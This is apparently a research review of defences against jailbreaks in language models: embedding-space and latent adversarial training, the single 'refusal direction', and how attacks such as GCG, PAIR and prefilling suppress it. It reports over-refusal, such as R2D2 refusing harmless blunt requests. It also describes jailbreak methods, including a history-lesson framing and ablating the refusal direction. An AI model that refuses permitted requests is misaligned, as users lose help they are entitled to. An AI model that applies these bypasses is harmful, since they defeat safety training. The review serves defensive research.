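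GCG's success rate fell sharply in every model. PAIR's success rate changed much less consistently. C-AdvUL cut it from 87.5% to 10% in Zephyr but made little difference in Mistral and none in Phi-3-Mini. Phi-3-Mini with C-AdvIPO resisted all three attacks completely, but 17.5% of requests succeeded when the prompt included 64 examples of compliant answers.

The trained models lost between 0.2 and 1.8 points on MT-Bench. They lost at most 3.6 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Zephyr had one of the largest gains in robustness and the largest loss on MT-Bench.

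### Refusing harmless requests

Tests such as MMLU can miss over-refusal because researchers usually run them without the chat template, the markers that format text as a conversation. A model can therefore score well even if it refuses most requests in a conversation. When Xhonneux and colleagues put 5,700 MMLU questions inside the template, R2D2 refused 308 and Zephyr trained with C-AdvUL refused 217. None of their other trained models refused more than 20.

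They also wrote the 40 harmless requests in the table, phrasing them as blunt imperatives like those in HarmBench. R2D2 answered fewer than half. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it began "Could you please". The same rewording also got it to answer a request for bomb-making instructions. R2D2 had apparently learned to refuse blunt imperatives as well as harmful content.

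Tests on a politely worded version of HarmBench confirmed the weakness, with R2D2 complying with 12.5% of requests, although GCG never succeeded against it in the same team's tests. The true figure may be higher, because Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that the judge sometimes marked harmful answers as safe. C-AdvUL reduced Zephyr's compliance with polite requests from 52.5% to zero, but Mistral still complied with 15% after the same training. Both methods trained the model to give the same fixed refusal every time and took harmful requests from a dataset with a narrow style, which makes this kind of overfitting likely.

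### Does robustness carry over from embeddings to words?

A bound ε on embedding perturbations excludes many jailbreaks, as does a bound on activation perturbations. Replacing a token probably moves the embedding at that position by much more than ε, and a suffix adds new tokens. If the trained model also resists these jailbreaks, it must have learned something more general than how to resist perturbations within the bound.

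Xhonneux and colleagues' best evidence that robustness to perturbed embeddings carries over to text attacks is that GCG and AutoDAN success rates fell across all five models. To check whether the perturbations were necessary, they repeated the IPO training without them, though only for C-AdvIPO. GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points in Gemma and rose by 2.5 points in Phi-3-Mini, so preference training alone did not explain the gains. Training with a one-step attack instead of a ten-step one still lowered GCG's success rate on Gemma by 62.5 points, which suggests that training does not require precise worst-case perturbations.

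Models with a lower loss under the embedding attack also had a lower loss under GCG, with a reported correlation of 0.99. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the reported p-value of 0.0075 matches a sample of only four models, all of them versions of Gemma trained with C-AdvIPO. The correlation also doesn't cover PAIR, where the results were least consistent.

Later work has been less encouraging about embedding perturbations alone. *MixAT* (2025) combines them with discrete attacks, and its experiments suggest that robustness generalises less easily when training uses only continuous perturbations or a limited set of discrete attacks. *SecPO* (2026) studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model processes. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on fixed text attacks left an attack success rate of 1.8%, while six ways of adding embedding attacks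 to its training left rates between 2.2% and 7.0%. Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, and the baseline was already low, but the result shows the benefit depends on the setting.

### Fu and Wang's theory

In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) offer a mathematical explanation for why robustness might carry over. They study a much simpler model that learns a linear relationship between x and y from N examples in its prompt, then predicts y for a new x. The model has a single linear attention layer and a matrix W, which turns each x into an embedding.

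During training, the attacker may shift the embedding of every example by up to ε. During testing, the attacker instead changes the last M examples before the embedding step, by up to ρ each, which stands in for an adversarial suffix. Fu and Wang prove that the expected error R under the test attack satisfies

$$R \le O\!\left(\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_{i=1}^{d} \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4}\right) + O(1)$$

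where d is the number of embedding dimensions and σᵢ are the singular values of W, which measure how much W stretches vectors in different directions. The O notation leaves out constant factors. Since ε appears only in the denominator, training against larger embedding perturbations lowers the bound on the error from changes to the input.

Intuitively, a change to the input reaches the attention layer only as a change to the embeddings. If W stretches vectors by at most σ_max, an input change of length ρ becomes an embedding change of length at most ρσ_max. When ρσ_max is below ε, the training attack already included that change. The bound also gives a guarantee when ρσ_max is larger, but this guarantee weakens as M and ρ grow.

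The proof covers far less than a jailbroken chat model. The formula is only an upper bound on the error, so reducing it does not prove that the error itself falls, and the O(1) term remains however large ε becomes. For a given W, ε makes little difference unless it is comparable to the smallest singular value. To get a solution, Fu and Wang had to replace the original training problem with an easier one that minimises an upper bound on its loss. Their test attacker also makes continuous changes to numbers, whereas a jailbreaker has to choose words, so the theory does not address the difference between small perturbations and whole-token swaps.

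Robustness in this model can also reduce usefulness. In Fu and Wang's formula, the trained model's prediction shrinks towards zero as ε grows, for a fixed W. A model that always predicts zero is immune to changes in its examples because it ignores them, much as a chat model that refuses everything is immune to jailbreaks.

The bound is smaller when W has no very large or very small singular values, so Fu and Wang modified C-AdvUL by adding a penalty on the variance of the singular values. They tested it on six chat models and measured helpfulness by how often a judge preferred a model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model, with a correction for length. The original C-AdvUL loss greatly reduced helpfulness. For example, Mistral 7B's score fell from 91.0% to 15.8%.

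The penalty's effects varied by model. In Llama 2 7B, GCG's success rate fell from 23.6% with C-AdvUL to 15.6% with the penalty, while helpfulness stayed about the same. In Vicuna 7B, helpfulness rose from 36.7% to 65.1%, but PAIR's success rate also rose, from 7.8% to 16.0%. In Llama 3.1 8B, helpfulness fell from 45.7% to 29.7%.

These experiments only weakly support the theory, because Fu and Wang changed two things at once. They gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.5 in ordinary C-AdvUL but 0.1 in the version with the penalty, and a smaller weight alone could make a model more helpful. Varying the penalty strength between 0.2 and 1.0 also had no consistent effect on robustness or helpfulness in the two models where they tried it.

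## Targeted latent adversarial training (July 2024)

In July 2024, Sheshadri and colleagues combined two earlier forms of adversarial training. R2D2 and C-AdvUL train a model against attacks that change only the input to elicit a particular harmful answer, while Casper and colleagues used attacks that change inner activations without targeting a particular answer. The combined method searches for a perturbation of the inner activations that makes the model give a specified harmful answer, then trains the model to refuse despite the perturbation.

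They designed this targeted form of LAT to strengthen existing fine-tuning methods. Like Casper and colleagues, they doubted that fine-tuning alone removes harmful abilities. They hoped that attacking activations would remove the internal mechanisms that produce harmful behaviour, but their experiments measured only the behaviour.

### The training data

Each training example for jailbreaks consists of a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful answer. Sheshadri and colleagues generated the requests with Mistral 7B, prompting it with a few examples from AdvBench, an existing collection of harmful requests. To keep the set varied, they discarded very short and very long requests, grouped the rest by similarity and took one from each group. Zephyr 7B, which complies with most harmful requests, wrote the harmful answers. Llama-2-7B-chat, instructed to refuse, wrote the refusals.

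The refusals can therefore differ from one request to the next, whereas R2D2 and C-AdvUL train on one fixed sentence. This may reduce the overfitting that Xhonneux and colleagues found in those two methods. The requests still come from one generator and one source of examples, so they probably vary little in style.

The training also uses harmless conversations from UltraChat, the same dataset that R2D2 uses.

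### The attack, defence and benign losses

Let x be a harmful request, y its refusal and ŷ its harmful answer. Write P_δ(y) for the probability that the model answers x with y while the perturbation δ is present in its activations. The search program looks for the δ that minimises the attack loss:

$$L_{attack} = -\log P_\delta(\hat{y}) - \log\big(1 - P_\delta(y)\big)$$

This loss falls as the harmful answer becomes more likely and the refusal becomes less likely. The defence loss has the same form with the two answers swapped:

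$$L_{defence} = -\log P_\delta(y) - \log\big(1 - P_\delta(\hat{y})\big)$$

These are the toward and away losses of refusal training, computed while the model is under attack. The trainer adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimise them.

A made-up example shows why the attack makes training more effective. Suppose that without a perturbation the model gives the refusal a probability of 0.9 and the harmful answer a probability of 0.05. The defence loss is −log 0.9 − log 0.95, or about 0.16, so the model has little left to learn from this request. If the search then finds a perturbation that changes the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.7, the attack loss falls from 5.30 to 0.58 and the defence loss rises to 2.81. Training on the same request can now strengthen the refusal.

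Mądry and colleagues had the attacker maximise the same loss that the trainer minimises, whereas the attacker here minimises a separate loss. An attacker that maximised the defence loss could do so mostly by making the refusal unlikely. In the example, the slope of the defence loss is −1 with respect to log P(y) but only 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05, with respect to log P(ŷ). Making harmful text more likely would therefore add little to the loss until that text was already fairly likely.

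The attack loss pushes towards the harmful answer with a constant slope of 1. Its push against the refusal has a slope of 0.9/0.1 = 9 at the start, when the refusal's probability is 0.9, and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 once that probability falls to 0.2. The attacker therefore suppresses the refusal first and then concentrates on the harmful answer. However, the min-max guarantee no longer applies exactly, because the δ that minimises the attack loss may not maximise the defence loss.

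A later version of the method avoids this mismatch. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives it as a single min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \max_\delta \; L\big(g(f(x)+\delta), y\big) - L\big(g(f(x)+\delta), \hat{y}\big)$$

Here L is −log of the answer's probability, and f and g are again the lower and upper parts of the model. The attacker's objective weights both answers equally, however likely they are, and the trainer optimizes the same objective in the opposite direction.

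The last part of the objective protects the model's ordinary abilities, and Sheshadri and colleagues used two forms of it. For a harmless request x_u with a good answer y_u, they are

$$L_{SFT} = -\log P_\theta(y_u \mid x_u), \qquad L_{KL} = \mathrm{KL}\big[P_0(\cdot \mid x_u) \,\|\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid x_u)\big]$$

The first is the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss, which is the same as R2D2's utility loss. The second uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of P_0, a frozen copy of the original model. Both are computed without the perturbation, and the full training loss is the defence loss plus one of these two.

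Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesised that the choice between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and a KL loss matters most when the model's own answers are better than the dataset's. SFT would then pull the model towards worse answers, while the KL loss would only keep it close to its original behaviour. They found that the KL loss generally worked better, but their published comparison can't confirm the hypothesis because they used only SFT for Llama-2-7B-chat and only KL for Llama-3-8B-instruct.

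### One round of training

To defend against jailbreaks, the method perturbs the residual stream at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30.

1. Take a batch of triples and set up a perturbation at each of the four layers, at the positions of the prompt's tokens.
2. Run PGD on all four perturbations together to lower the attack loss, keeping each layer's perturbation within its own L2 bound ε.
3. Hold the perturbations fixed, compute the defence loss, add the benign loss on unperturbed harmless conversations and update θ.

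The attacker is stronger than one that perturbs a single layer with the same ε, because each layer has its own bound. If the layers in between passed the perturbations on unchanged, four in the same direction could move the final residual stream by up to 4ε. The attacker can also use different layers for different purposes, for example by weakening the model's recognition of harm at layer 8 and pushing the output towards particular words at layer 30.

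Layer 30 is close to the end of Llama-2-7B-chat, which has 32 layers. Jermyn had proposed not letting the attacker perturb the last few layers, since a change there can force almost any output. In this method, only the perturbation limit ε prevents that. Perturbing layer 30 may therefore teach the model less about recognising disguised requests than perturbing layer 8, although the experiments don't compare the four layers individually.

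The perturbation applies only to the prompt's positions, so it affects the answer's tokens only through attention. C-AdvUL has the same restriction. A prefilling attack puts harmful words into the answer itself, so resistance to prefilling has to come from generalisation or from the away loss on the harmful answers.

### Results on Llama-2-7B-chat

Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat in four ways. The first was refusal training (RT) alone, which used the toward and away losses with no adversary. The other three combined RT with R2D2, with embedding-space training, or with both embedding-space training and LAT. The team trained each version three times with different random seeds.

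They measured robustness using plain requests and five attacks. AutoPrompt is an older attack that, like GCG, uses gradients to search over tokens, and the many-shot attack here includes a GCG suffix. The StrongREJECT grader, running on GPT-4o, judged the responses. To measure over-refusal, they had GPT-4 write harmless requests in the style of the harmful ones and counted refusals by matching phrases. MT-Bench scores are from a single-turn version and range from 0 to 1. Other figures in the table are percentages, and each ± is one standard error.

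| Measure | Original | RT | RT + R2D2 | RT + embedding-space training | RT + embedding-space training + LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.4 | 45.6 ± 1.2 | 44.1 ± 0.1 | 44.8 ± 0.3 | 45.4 ± 0.1 |
| MT-Bench | 0.633 | 0.632 ± 0.045 | 0.569 ± 0.029 | 0.622 ± 0.002 | 0.586 ± 0.007 |
| Harmless requests answered | 97.6 | 93.6 ± 3.5 | 93.8 ± 2.1 | 94.4 ± 2.8 | 96.2 ± 1.6 |
| Plain request | 0.0 | 2.2 ± 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 0.0 |
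| PAIR | 17.7 | 12.2 ± 5.3 | 6.5 ± 0.3 | 3.0 ± 1.2 | 2.5 ± 0.6 |
| Prefilling | 27.7 | 10.6 ± 3.9 | 7.3 ± 1.6 | 4.3 ± 2.1 | 2.9 ± 1.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 8.2 | 11.1 ± 5.6 | 0.0 | 0.7 ± 0.1 | 0.6 ± 0.4 |
| GCG | 16.8 | 21.0 ± 10.4 | 0.7 ± 0.3 | 1.9 ± 0.3 | 0.7 ± 0.4 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 20.8 | 10.2 ± 5.1 | 2.6 ± 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The last column has the lowest or joint-lowest success rate in every row except AutoPrompt, where R2D2 reached zero. The combined method also kept more general ability than R2D2 on all three measures and used over 700 times fewer forward and backward passes during training.

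The best-performing model combines refusal training, embedding-space training and LAT, with embedding-space training accounting for most of the improvement. Averaged over the six attack rows, the success rate was 15.2% for the original model, 11.2% after refusal training, 1.7% with embedding-space training added and 1.1% with LAT added as well. LAT's own contribution is the difference between the last two columns, which averages only 0.6 percentage points.

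LAT's clearest gain was against GCG, where the success rate fell from 1.9% to 0.7%. The differences for PAIR, prefilling and AutoPrompt were smaller than the standard errors. Attack success rates were already so low, at least with this judge, that LAT had little room to show a benefit. The MT-Bench score fell from 0.622 to 0.586, a clear loss given how little the runs varied.

The experiment also lacks a model trained with refusal training and LAT but without the embedding attack, so the table doesn't show whether LAT alone does as well as embedding-space training alone. If it does, the two would be largely interchangeable.

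GCG succeeded 21.0% of the time on average against models given refusal training without an adversary, more often than against the original model. The standard error of 10.4 points over three runs implies a standard deviation of about 18 points, so some runs must have produced models far more vulnerable to GCG than others. Results for the adversarially trained models varied much less.

R2D2 answered 93.8% of harmless requests in this paper's tests, against 42.5% of the 40 used by Xhonneux and colleagues. The two tests used different harmless requests and different starting models, Llama-2-7B-chat in this paper and Zephyr in theirs. Over-refusal depends on both, so LAT's 96.2% may not hold for other models or requests either.

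### Results on Llama-3-8B-instruct

For Llama-3-8B-instruct, Sheshadri and colleagues compared refusal training with two versions of the full combination. In the targeted version, the attacker tries to bring out the harmful answer. In the untargeted version, it only tries to stop the model from refusing. The measures, judge and number of runs were the same as before.

| Measure | Original | RT | RT + embedding-space training + untargeted LAT | RT + embedding-space training + targeted LAT |
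|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.8 | 63.9 ± 0.0 | 63.6 ± 0.1 | 61.3 ± 0.9 |
| MT-Bench | 0.839 | 0.836 ± 0.009 | 0.836 ± 0.004 | 0.829 ± 0.013 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 99.8 |
| Plain request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 ± 1.0 | 9.9 ± 0.3 | 3.3 ± 1.0 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 ± 1.6 | 37.5 ± 1.3 | 6.8 ± 2.1 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 ± 0.4 | 0.7 ± 0.4 | 0.0 |
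| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 ± 1.2 | 7.6 ± 0.4 | 0.9 ± 0.2 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 ± 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Targeted LAT reduced the success rate of prefilling from 48.8% to 6.8% and that of GCG from 19.7% to 0.9%. Refusal training alone achieved about five-sixths of each reduction. Adding adversarial attacks to the training made more difference against PAIR, whose success rate rose with refusal training alone and fell only when the attacks were included.

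The Llama-3 results have no row for refusal training plus embedding-space training without LAT, so they show the combined effect of the two adversarial methods but not how much LAT contributed. Only the Llama-2 experiment separates their effects.

However, the full combination scored 2.5 points lower on MMLU than the original model. It also did worse than refusal training on all three measures of general ability, although the differences in MT-Bench and in harmless requests answered were tiny. Untargeted LAT lost only 0.2 points on MMLU, so most of the loss seems to come from defending against an attacker with a specific harmful goal.

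Sheshadri and colleagues tried to jailbreak the trained models by hand and found it fairly difficult. One approach that worked was to present the request as curiosity after a school history lesson, asking about the history of an improvised weapon and then how people make one. These prompts are fluent English with no strange tokens, the kind of prompt that R2D2 handled worst. The team released the models from all three runs of both refusal training and the full combination so that other researchers could attack them too.

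### With and without a target

LAT stopped every plain harmful request and every many-shot attack with or without a target, and AutoPrompt succeeded less than 1% of the time against either version. Adding a target lowered the success rate of PAIR from 9.9% to 3.3% and of GCG from 7.6% to 0.9%. The largest drop in percentage points was for prefilling, from 37.5% to 6.8%.

Against prefilling and GCG, the untargeted version also did worse than refusal training without an adversary. For prefilling, this may be because the untargeted adversary only attacks the decision to refuse. Training then concentrates on protecting that decision, which a prefilling attack skips by starting the answer for the model. A targeted adversary moves the model into states from which it would go on to write the harmful answer, so training has to teach it to refuse from those states. This conjecture does not explain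 the GCG result, because GCG attacks the prompt.

The comparison used one model and one set of hyperparameters per version, so a different bound or set of layers might narrow the gap. Still, for jailbreaks it supports the reasoning behind targeted LAT, which is that developers already know what the failure looks like and that using this knowledge helps. The experiment does not test failures that nobody can describe in advance, for which Casper and colleagues had developed the untargeted version.

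### The effect of the judge

Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the jailbreak evaluation with the HarmBench judge, which counted considerably more attacks as successful. Each cell below gives the StrongREJECT percentage, then the HarmBench percentage.

| Attack | Llama-3, original | Llama-3, RT + embedding-space training + LAT | Llama-2, RT + embedding-space training | Llama-2, RT + embedding-space training + LAT |
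|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6 / 10.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.2 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 0.3 |
| PAIR | 8.9 / 54.0 | 3.3 / 9.3 | 3.0 / 17.7 | 2.5 / 5.0 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 / 72.9 | 6.8 / 10.1 | 4.3 / 14.6 | 2.9 / 12.2 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1 / 27.1 | 0.0 / 0.3 | 0.7 / 2.1 | 0.6 / 2.1 |
| GCG | 19.7 / 59.6 | 0.9 / 2.1 | 1.9 / 8.0 | 0.7 / 1.8 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5 / 32.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

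GCG succeeded against the unprotected Llama-3 model 19.7% of the time according to one judge and 59.6% according to the other. For PAIR, the rates were 8.9% and 54.0%. The gap between the judges was largest for many-shot attacks on the unprotected Llama-2 model, where the rates were 20.8% and 94.9%.

Sheshadri and colleagues correctly reported that the broad pattern was the same with both judges. The protected models kept low attack success rates, and refusal training was the weakest of the four methods on Llama-2-7B-chat. But the size of the benefit depended heavily on the judge. On Llama-3, the full combination lowered PAIR's success rate by 5.6 percentage points with the StrongREJECT judge and by 44.7 points with the HarmBench judge.

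LAT's contribution also looks larger with the HarmBench judge. On Llama-2-7B-chat, adding LAT to embedding-space training cut PAIR's success rate from 17.7% to 5.0% and GCG's from 8.0% to 1.8%. Both drops were much larger than the standard errors. The average success rate over the six rows halved, from 7.2% to 3.6%. LAT still made no difference to AutoPrompt or many-shot attacks, and the improvement for prefilling was small relative to the noise.

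The two sets of results may differ because of how the judges score answers. The HarmBench judge counts a model's attempt at a harmful task even if it would not work, while StrongREJECT's rubric is stricter about usefulness. The model without LAT may more often have complied with PAIR requests without giving much usable help, and LAT may have stopped that. If so, LAT made refusals more consistent but prevented few answers that would have helped an attacker.

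Neither judge is fully reliable. After reading some of the answers, Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that in some cases most of the successes StrongREJECT reported might be false positives. The true success rates could therefore be lower than those in the main tables, and differences of one or two points between methods may be due to judge errors.

### Backdoors and unlearning

Sheshadri and colleagues also used targeted LAT to remove backdoors (trojans) and to make models forget dangerous knowledge. To remove backdoors, they added LAT to direct preference optimisation, a preference-training method, without giving the training process any knowledge of the keywords that trigger harmful answers. They tested five backdoored models, using a reward model that gives safer answers higher scores. With the keyword present, the average score was −9.3 before training, −6.3 after preference training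 alone and +1.9 with LAT added. For unlearning, they tested whether knowledge of biology and cyber attacks returned when they retrained a model repeatedly on two examples. This recovered 74.7% of the lost performance with the existing methods and 59.9% with LAT, so LAT reduced the recovery but did not prevent it.

### Practical difficulties

Targeted LAT is hard to configure. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the dataset, the attacked layers and the size of the perturbation all strongly influenced the results. These choices also interact. In one unlearning experiment, attacking a layer further from the one that the unlearning method modifies required a smaller perturbation, because otherwise the attack prevented the model from unlearning anything.

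Two later implementations use different settings. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* uses a bound of 6.0, with 16 attack steps on the embedding layer and layers 8, 16 and 24. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses the method to stop models from leaking private information, with a bound of 2.0 and 8 attack steps at four layers between 20% and 90% of the way through the model. It also adds the SFT and KL losses together instead of choosing one.

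| Setting | *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* | *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on the perturbation (L2) | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Attack steps per round | 16 | 8 |
| Model updates per round | 4 | 2 |
| Length of training | 500 steps | 60 rounds |

A bound of 6.0 is not necessarily three times as demanding as a bound of 2.0, because activations differ in length between models and layers. The same bound may allow a relatively large perturbation in one model or layer and a small one in another. With few or small attack steps, the search may also stop before it reaches the bound. Casper and colleagues had scaled their perturbations to each layer's activations, which makes bounds easier to compare.

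Both implementations train only low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model. In the privacy work, these amount to about 2.1% of the model's parameters. Updating the model several times per attack also reduces the computation in each round, but the perturbation is slightly out of date after the first update because it was computed for the earlier weights.

The shape of the bound is another open choice. Sheshadri and colleagues called an L2 ball "arguably unnatural" because it allows the same distance in every direction, while activations vary much more in some directions than in others. In an unlearning experiment, they rescaled the space so that the attacker could move further in the directions where activations vary more. The model forgot less but kept more of its general ability. They also switched to low-rank adapters in this experiment, so the rescaling may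 not be the only cause.

Training was often unstable. Sheshadri and colleagues found it essential to alternate LAT with ordinary supervised fine-tuning and to handle numerical errors, in which a calculation returns "not a number" and ruins the update. The losses are a likely source of these errors, since −log(1 − p) becomes infinite when the computer rounds p up to 1. The team also tried combining LAT with R2D2, but training was too unstable, so they left it for later work.

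All the models in these experiments had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and all the attacks were PGD perturbations of the residual stream. The privacy work in September 2026 still used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The same settings may not carry over to much larger models, which have wider residual streams and for which a loss of general ability would matter more. Sheshadri and colleagues suggested that interpretability findings could help design better latent attacks. They also proposed looking for a single perturbation that works across many requests, which they thought might be easier to interpret and might better target the main mechanisms behind a model's misbehaviour.

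## The refusal direction and what jailbreaks do to it (June to September 2024)

Interpretability researchers had already found something close to the single perturbation that Sheshadri and colleagues proposed looking for. In June 2024, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction in the residual stream controls refusal in each of 13 chat models. They had previewed the result in an April forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. In September, Yu and colleagues argued that jailbreaks work by suppressing this direction, and on that basis trained models to refuse without it.

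### Difference in means

To find the direction, Arditi and colleagues ran each model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones and recorded the residual stream. For layer l and token position i, the candidate direction is the difference between the two average activations:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{harmful}|}\sum_{x \in D_{harmful}} h_i^{(l)}(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_{harmless}|}\sum_{x \in D_{harmless}} h_i^{(l)}(x)$$

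Averaging reduces the effect of quirks in individual prompts, and subtracting cancels whatever the two sets share, such as being instructions in a chat format. The resulting vector captures how harmful requests differ from harmless ones on average, including any differences in topic or style, so it may not represent harm or refusal alone.

Each layer gives several candidates, one for each template token after the instruction. These tokens mark the end of the user's turn, so their activations can carry information about the whole request. Arditi and colleagues chose one candidate per model by testing its effects on held-out prompts. Removing it had to make the model refuse fewer harmful requests while hardly changing its answers to harmless ones, and adding it had to make the model refuse harmless requests.

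### Removing and adding the direction

Arditi and colleagues intervened on the direction to test whether the models use it, since two groups of prompts can differ along a direction that a model never uses. When they removed the direction from the residual stream at every layer, the models answered harmful requests they had previously refused, which shows that refusal depends on it. When they added the direction to the activations of harmless requests, the models refused those too, so it can trigger refusal even without a harmful request.

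The same pattern held in all 13 models, which ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the refusal direction had little effect on most tests of general ability. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

Arditi and colleagues cautioned that the direction might represent refusal, harm, danger or something with no simple name. They also found it in base models, which have had no chat or safety training and do not reliably refuse, so safety training probably uses a feature that already separates harmful from harmless text. All 13 models they studied were open-weight. They chose each model's direction with a heuristic, so a better one may exist in any of them.

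### Two ways to ablate a direction

Ablation means removing an activation's component along a chosen direction. Arditi and colleagues set the component to zero. Yu and colleagues set it to its average over harmless prompts. With r̂ for the refusal direction scaled to length 1, the two operations are

$$h' = h - \hat r \hat r^{\top} h \qquad \text{and} \qquad h' = h - \hat r \hat r^{\top} h + \bar r_{harmless}$$

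where r̄_harmless is the average of r̂r̂ᵀh over harmless prompts.

Suppose the harmful prompts have a mean activation of (4, 1) and the harmless prompts a mean of (1, 1). The difference is (3, 0), so r̂ is (1, 0) and ablation changes only the first number. For a harmful request with activation (5, 2), setting that number to zero gives (0, 2), and setting it to the harmless average gives (1, 2). The two results are close in this example.

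They can end up far apart because the difference in means gives the distance between the two groups but not their positions. In the next table, the groups stay 3 apart while both move along the direction. Each figure is the first number of an activation.

| Harmful mean | Harmless mean | Activation | After zeroing | After resetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 14 | 11 | 15 | 0 | 11 |
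| −1 | −4 | 0 | 0 | −4 |

In the second row, zeroing moves the activation 11 units past the harmless average, to a value that neither group comes near. In the third row, zeroing has no effect, and the activation still looks more harmful than the average harmful request. Resetting gives a typical harmless value every time.

Yu and colleagues plotted Llama-3-8B-Instruct's activations along the refusal direction and found that harmless prompts are not centred near zero. In early small experiments, zeroing the direction considerably worsened the model's performance. Arditi and colleagues had reported no such damage. Yu and colleagues suggest a possible reason, which is that harmless prompts lie much closer to zero in Gemma 2B, one of the models the earlier team used. This can't be the whole explanation, since their 13 models also included Llama-3-8B. The methods also differed in that Arditi and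 colleagues removed one chosen vector at every layer, whereas Yu and colleagues computed a separate vector for each layer.

### One adversarial suffix

Arditi and colleagues also tested how a jailbreak affects the activations of Qwen 1.8B Chat. They compared a single adversarial suffix that worked on many requests with a random suffix of the same length. The adversarial suffix greatly reduced the similarity between the model's activations and the refusal direction, to near the level seen with harmless requests, but the random suffix did not.

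They then traced the effect to attention heads, the units in each attention layer that determine which earlier tokens to read from. Some heads normally read the harmful instruction and write into the refusal direction. With the adversarial suffix in the prompt, these heads attended mostly to the suffix and wrote much less into the direction, so less information about the request reached the final token.

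This is a plausible explanation of how a gibberish suffix can stop a model from refusing. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that it is based on only one suffix and one small model.

### Four attacks on three models

Yu and colleagues tested the idea more widely. They ran GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and handwritten templates on 400 HarmBench requests against Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. For each attack, they kept only the prompts that succeeded according to the HarmBench judge. They then computed how far the attack had moved the average activation of the last token:

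$$r_A^{(l)} = \text{mean of } h^{(l)}(A(x)) \; - \; \text{mean of } h^{(l)}(x)$$

Here x is the original request and A(x) is the attacked version. If attacks work by suppressing the refusal direction, this shift should point the opposite way. To check, Yu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between r_A and −r, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. They computed r from 500 harmful requests in AdvBench and 500 harmless ones in Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions.

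In the toy example, suppose an attack moves the activation from (5, 2) to (2, 6). The shift is (−3, 4), which has length 5, and its cosine similarity with (−3, 0) is 9/(5 × 3) = 0.6. The attack moves the activation 3 units along the refusal direction, the full distance between the two groups, but it also moves it 4 units in a perpendicular direction. Only 0.6² = 36% of the shift's squared length therefore lies along the refusal direction.

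The average similarity was well above a random baseline for all four attacks and all three models, and the alignment appeared at every layer except the earliest. To get the baseline direction, Yu and colleagues mixed the harmful and harmless prompts, split them at random into two groups and took the difference between the group means.

This baseline rules out chance but little else. An attacked prompt is longer than the original and written in a different style, and either change could move activations towards those of ordinary instructions. The random suffix that Arditi and colleagues used is a stricter control, because it shows the effect of adding the same amount of meaningless text. Applying the four attacks to harmless requests would also be a stricter control.

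### Restoring the direction

Cosine similarity can't show that the shift causes the jailbreak, so Yu and colleagues reversed the shift. While the model processed the successful attack prompts, they set the activation's component along the refusal direction back to its average over the original harmful requests. In the toy example, this changes the attacked activation from (2, 6) to (4, 6) and leaves the rest of the attack's effect in place. Attack success rates fell sharply for every attack and model.

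The test may show only that the refusal direction can override attacks, not that attacks need to suppress it to work. Arditi and colleagues had shown that adding the direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. If a high value along the direction triggers refusal whatever the prompt contains, restoring it would also stop a jailbreak that had worked by some other route.

Yu and colleagues also measured general ability to check that the intervention had not damaged the models. MMLU scores fell by at most 0.8 points, and MT-Bench scores changed by at most 0.17 on a ten-point scale. It is unclear which intervention these scores describe, because the text refers to restoration but the table labels the rows as ablation. If they describe restoration, the models kept answering ordinary questions with the direction held at its harmful level. This would support the natural reading, but it would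 also mean that some other sign of harm in the activations contributes to refusal, which is hard to reconcile with the addition test.

### How universal is the mechanism?

Yu and colleagues called suppression of the refusal direction a "universal mechanism" of adversarial attacks. Elsewhere in the paper they attributed it to most existing attack methods, and this weaker claim fits the evidence better.

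Their analysis left out failed attacks, so it can't show whether suppressing the direction separates attacks that work from attacks that don't. Including only successful attacks also makes some alignment likely in advance, because the refusal direction contrasts requests the model mostly refuses with requests it mostly answers, and a successful jailbreak is by definition a request the model answers. At the last token, where the model is about to begin its reply, very different attacks might leave similar activations because they all end in compliance. Suppression of the direction would then be a shared result of several mechanisms.

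Four methods are also a small sample of the 116 attacks that Mia and colleagues later counted. The mechanism the analysis describes can't explain prefilling, which it left out. Prefilling doesn't change the request, and a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the activation at the end of the request stays the same. If prefilling affects the refusal direction at all, it does so later, in the answer.

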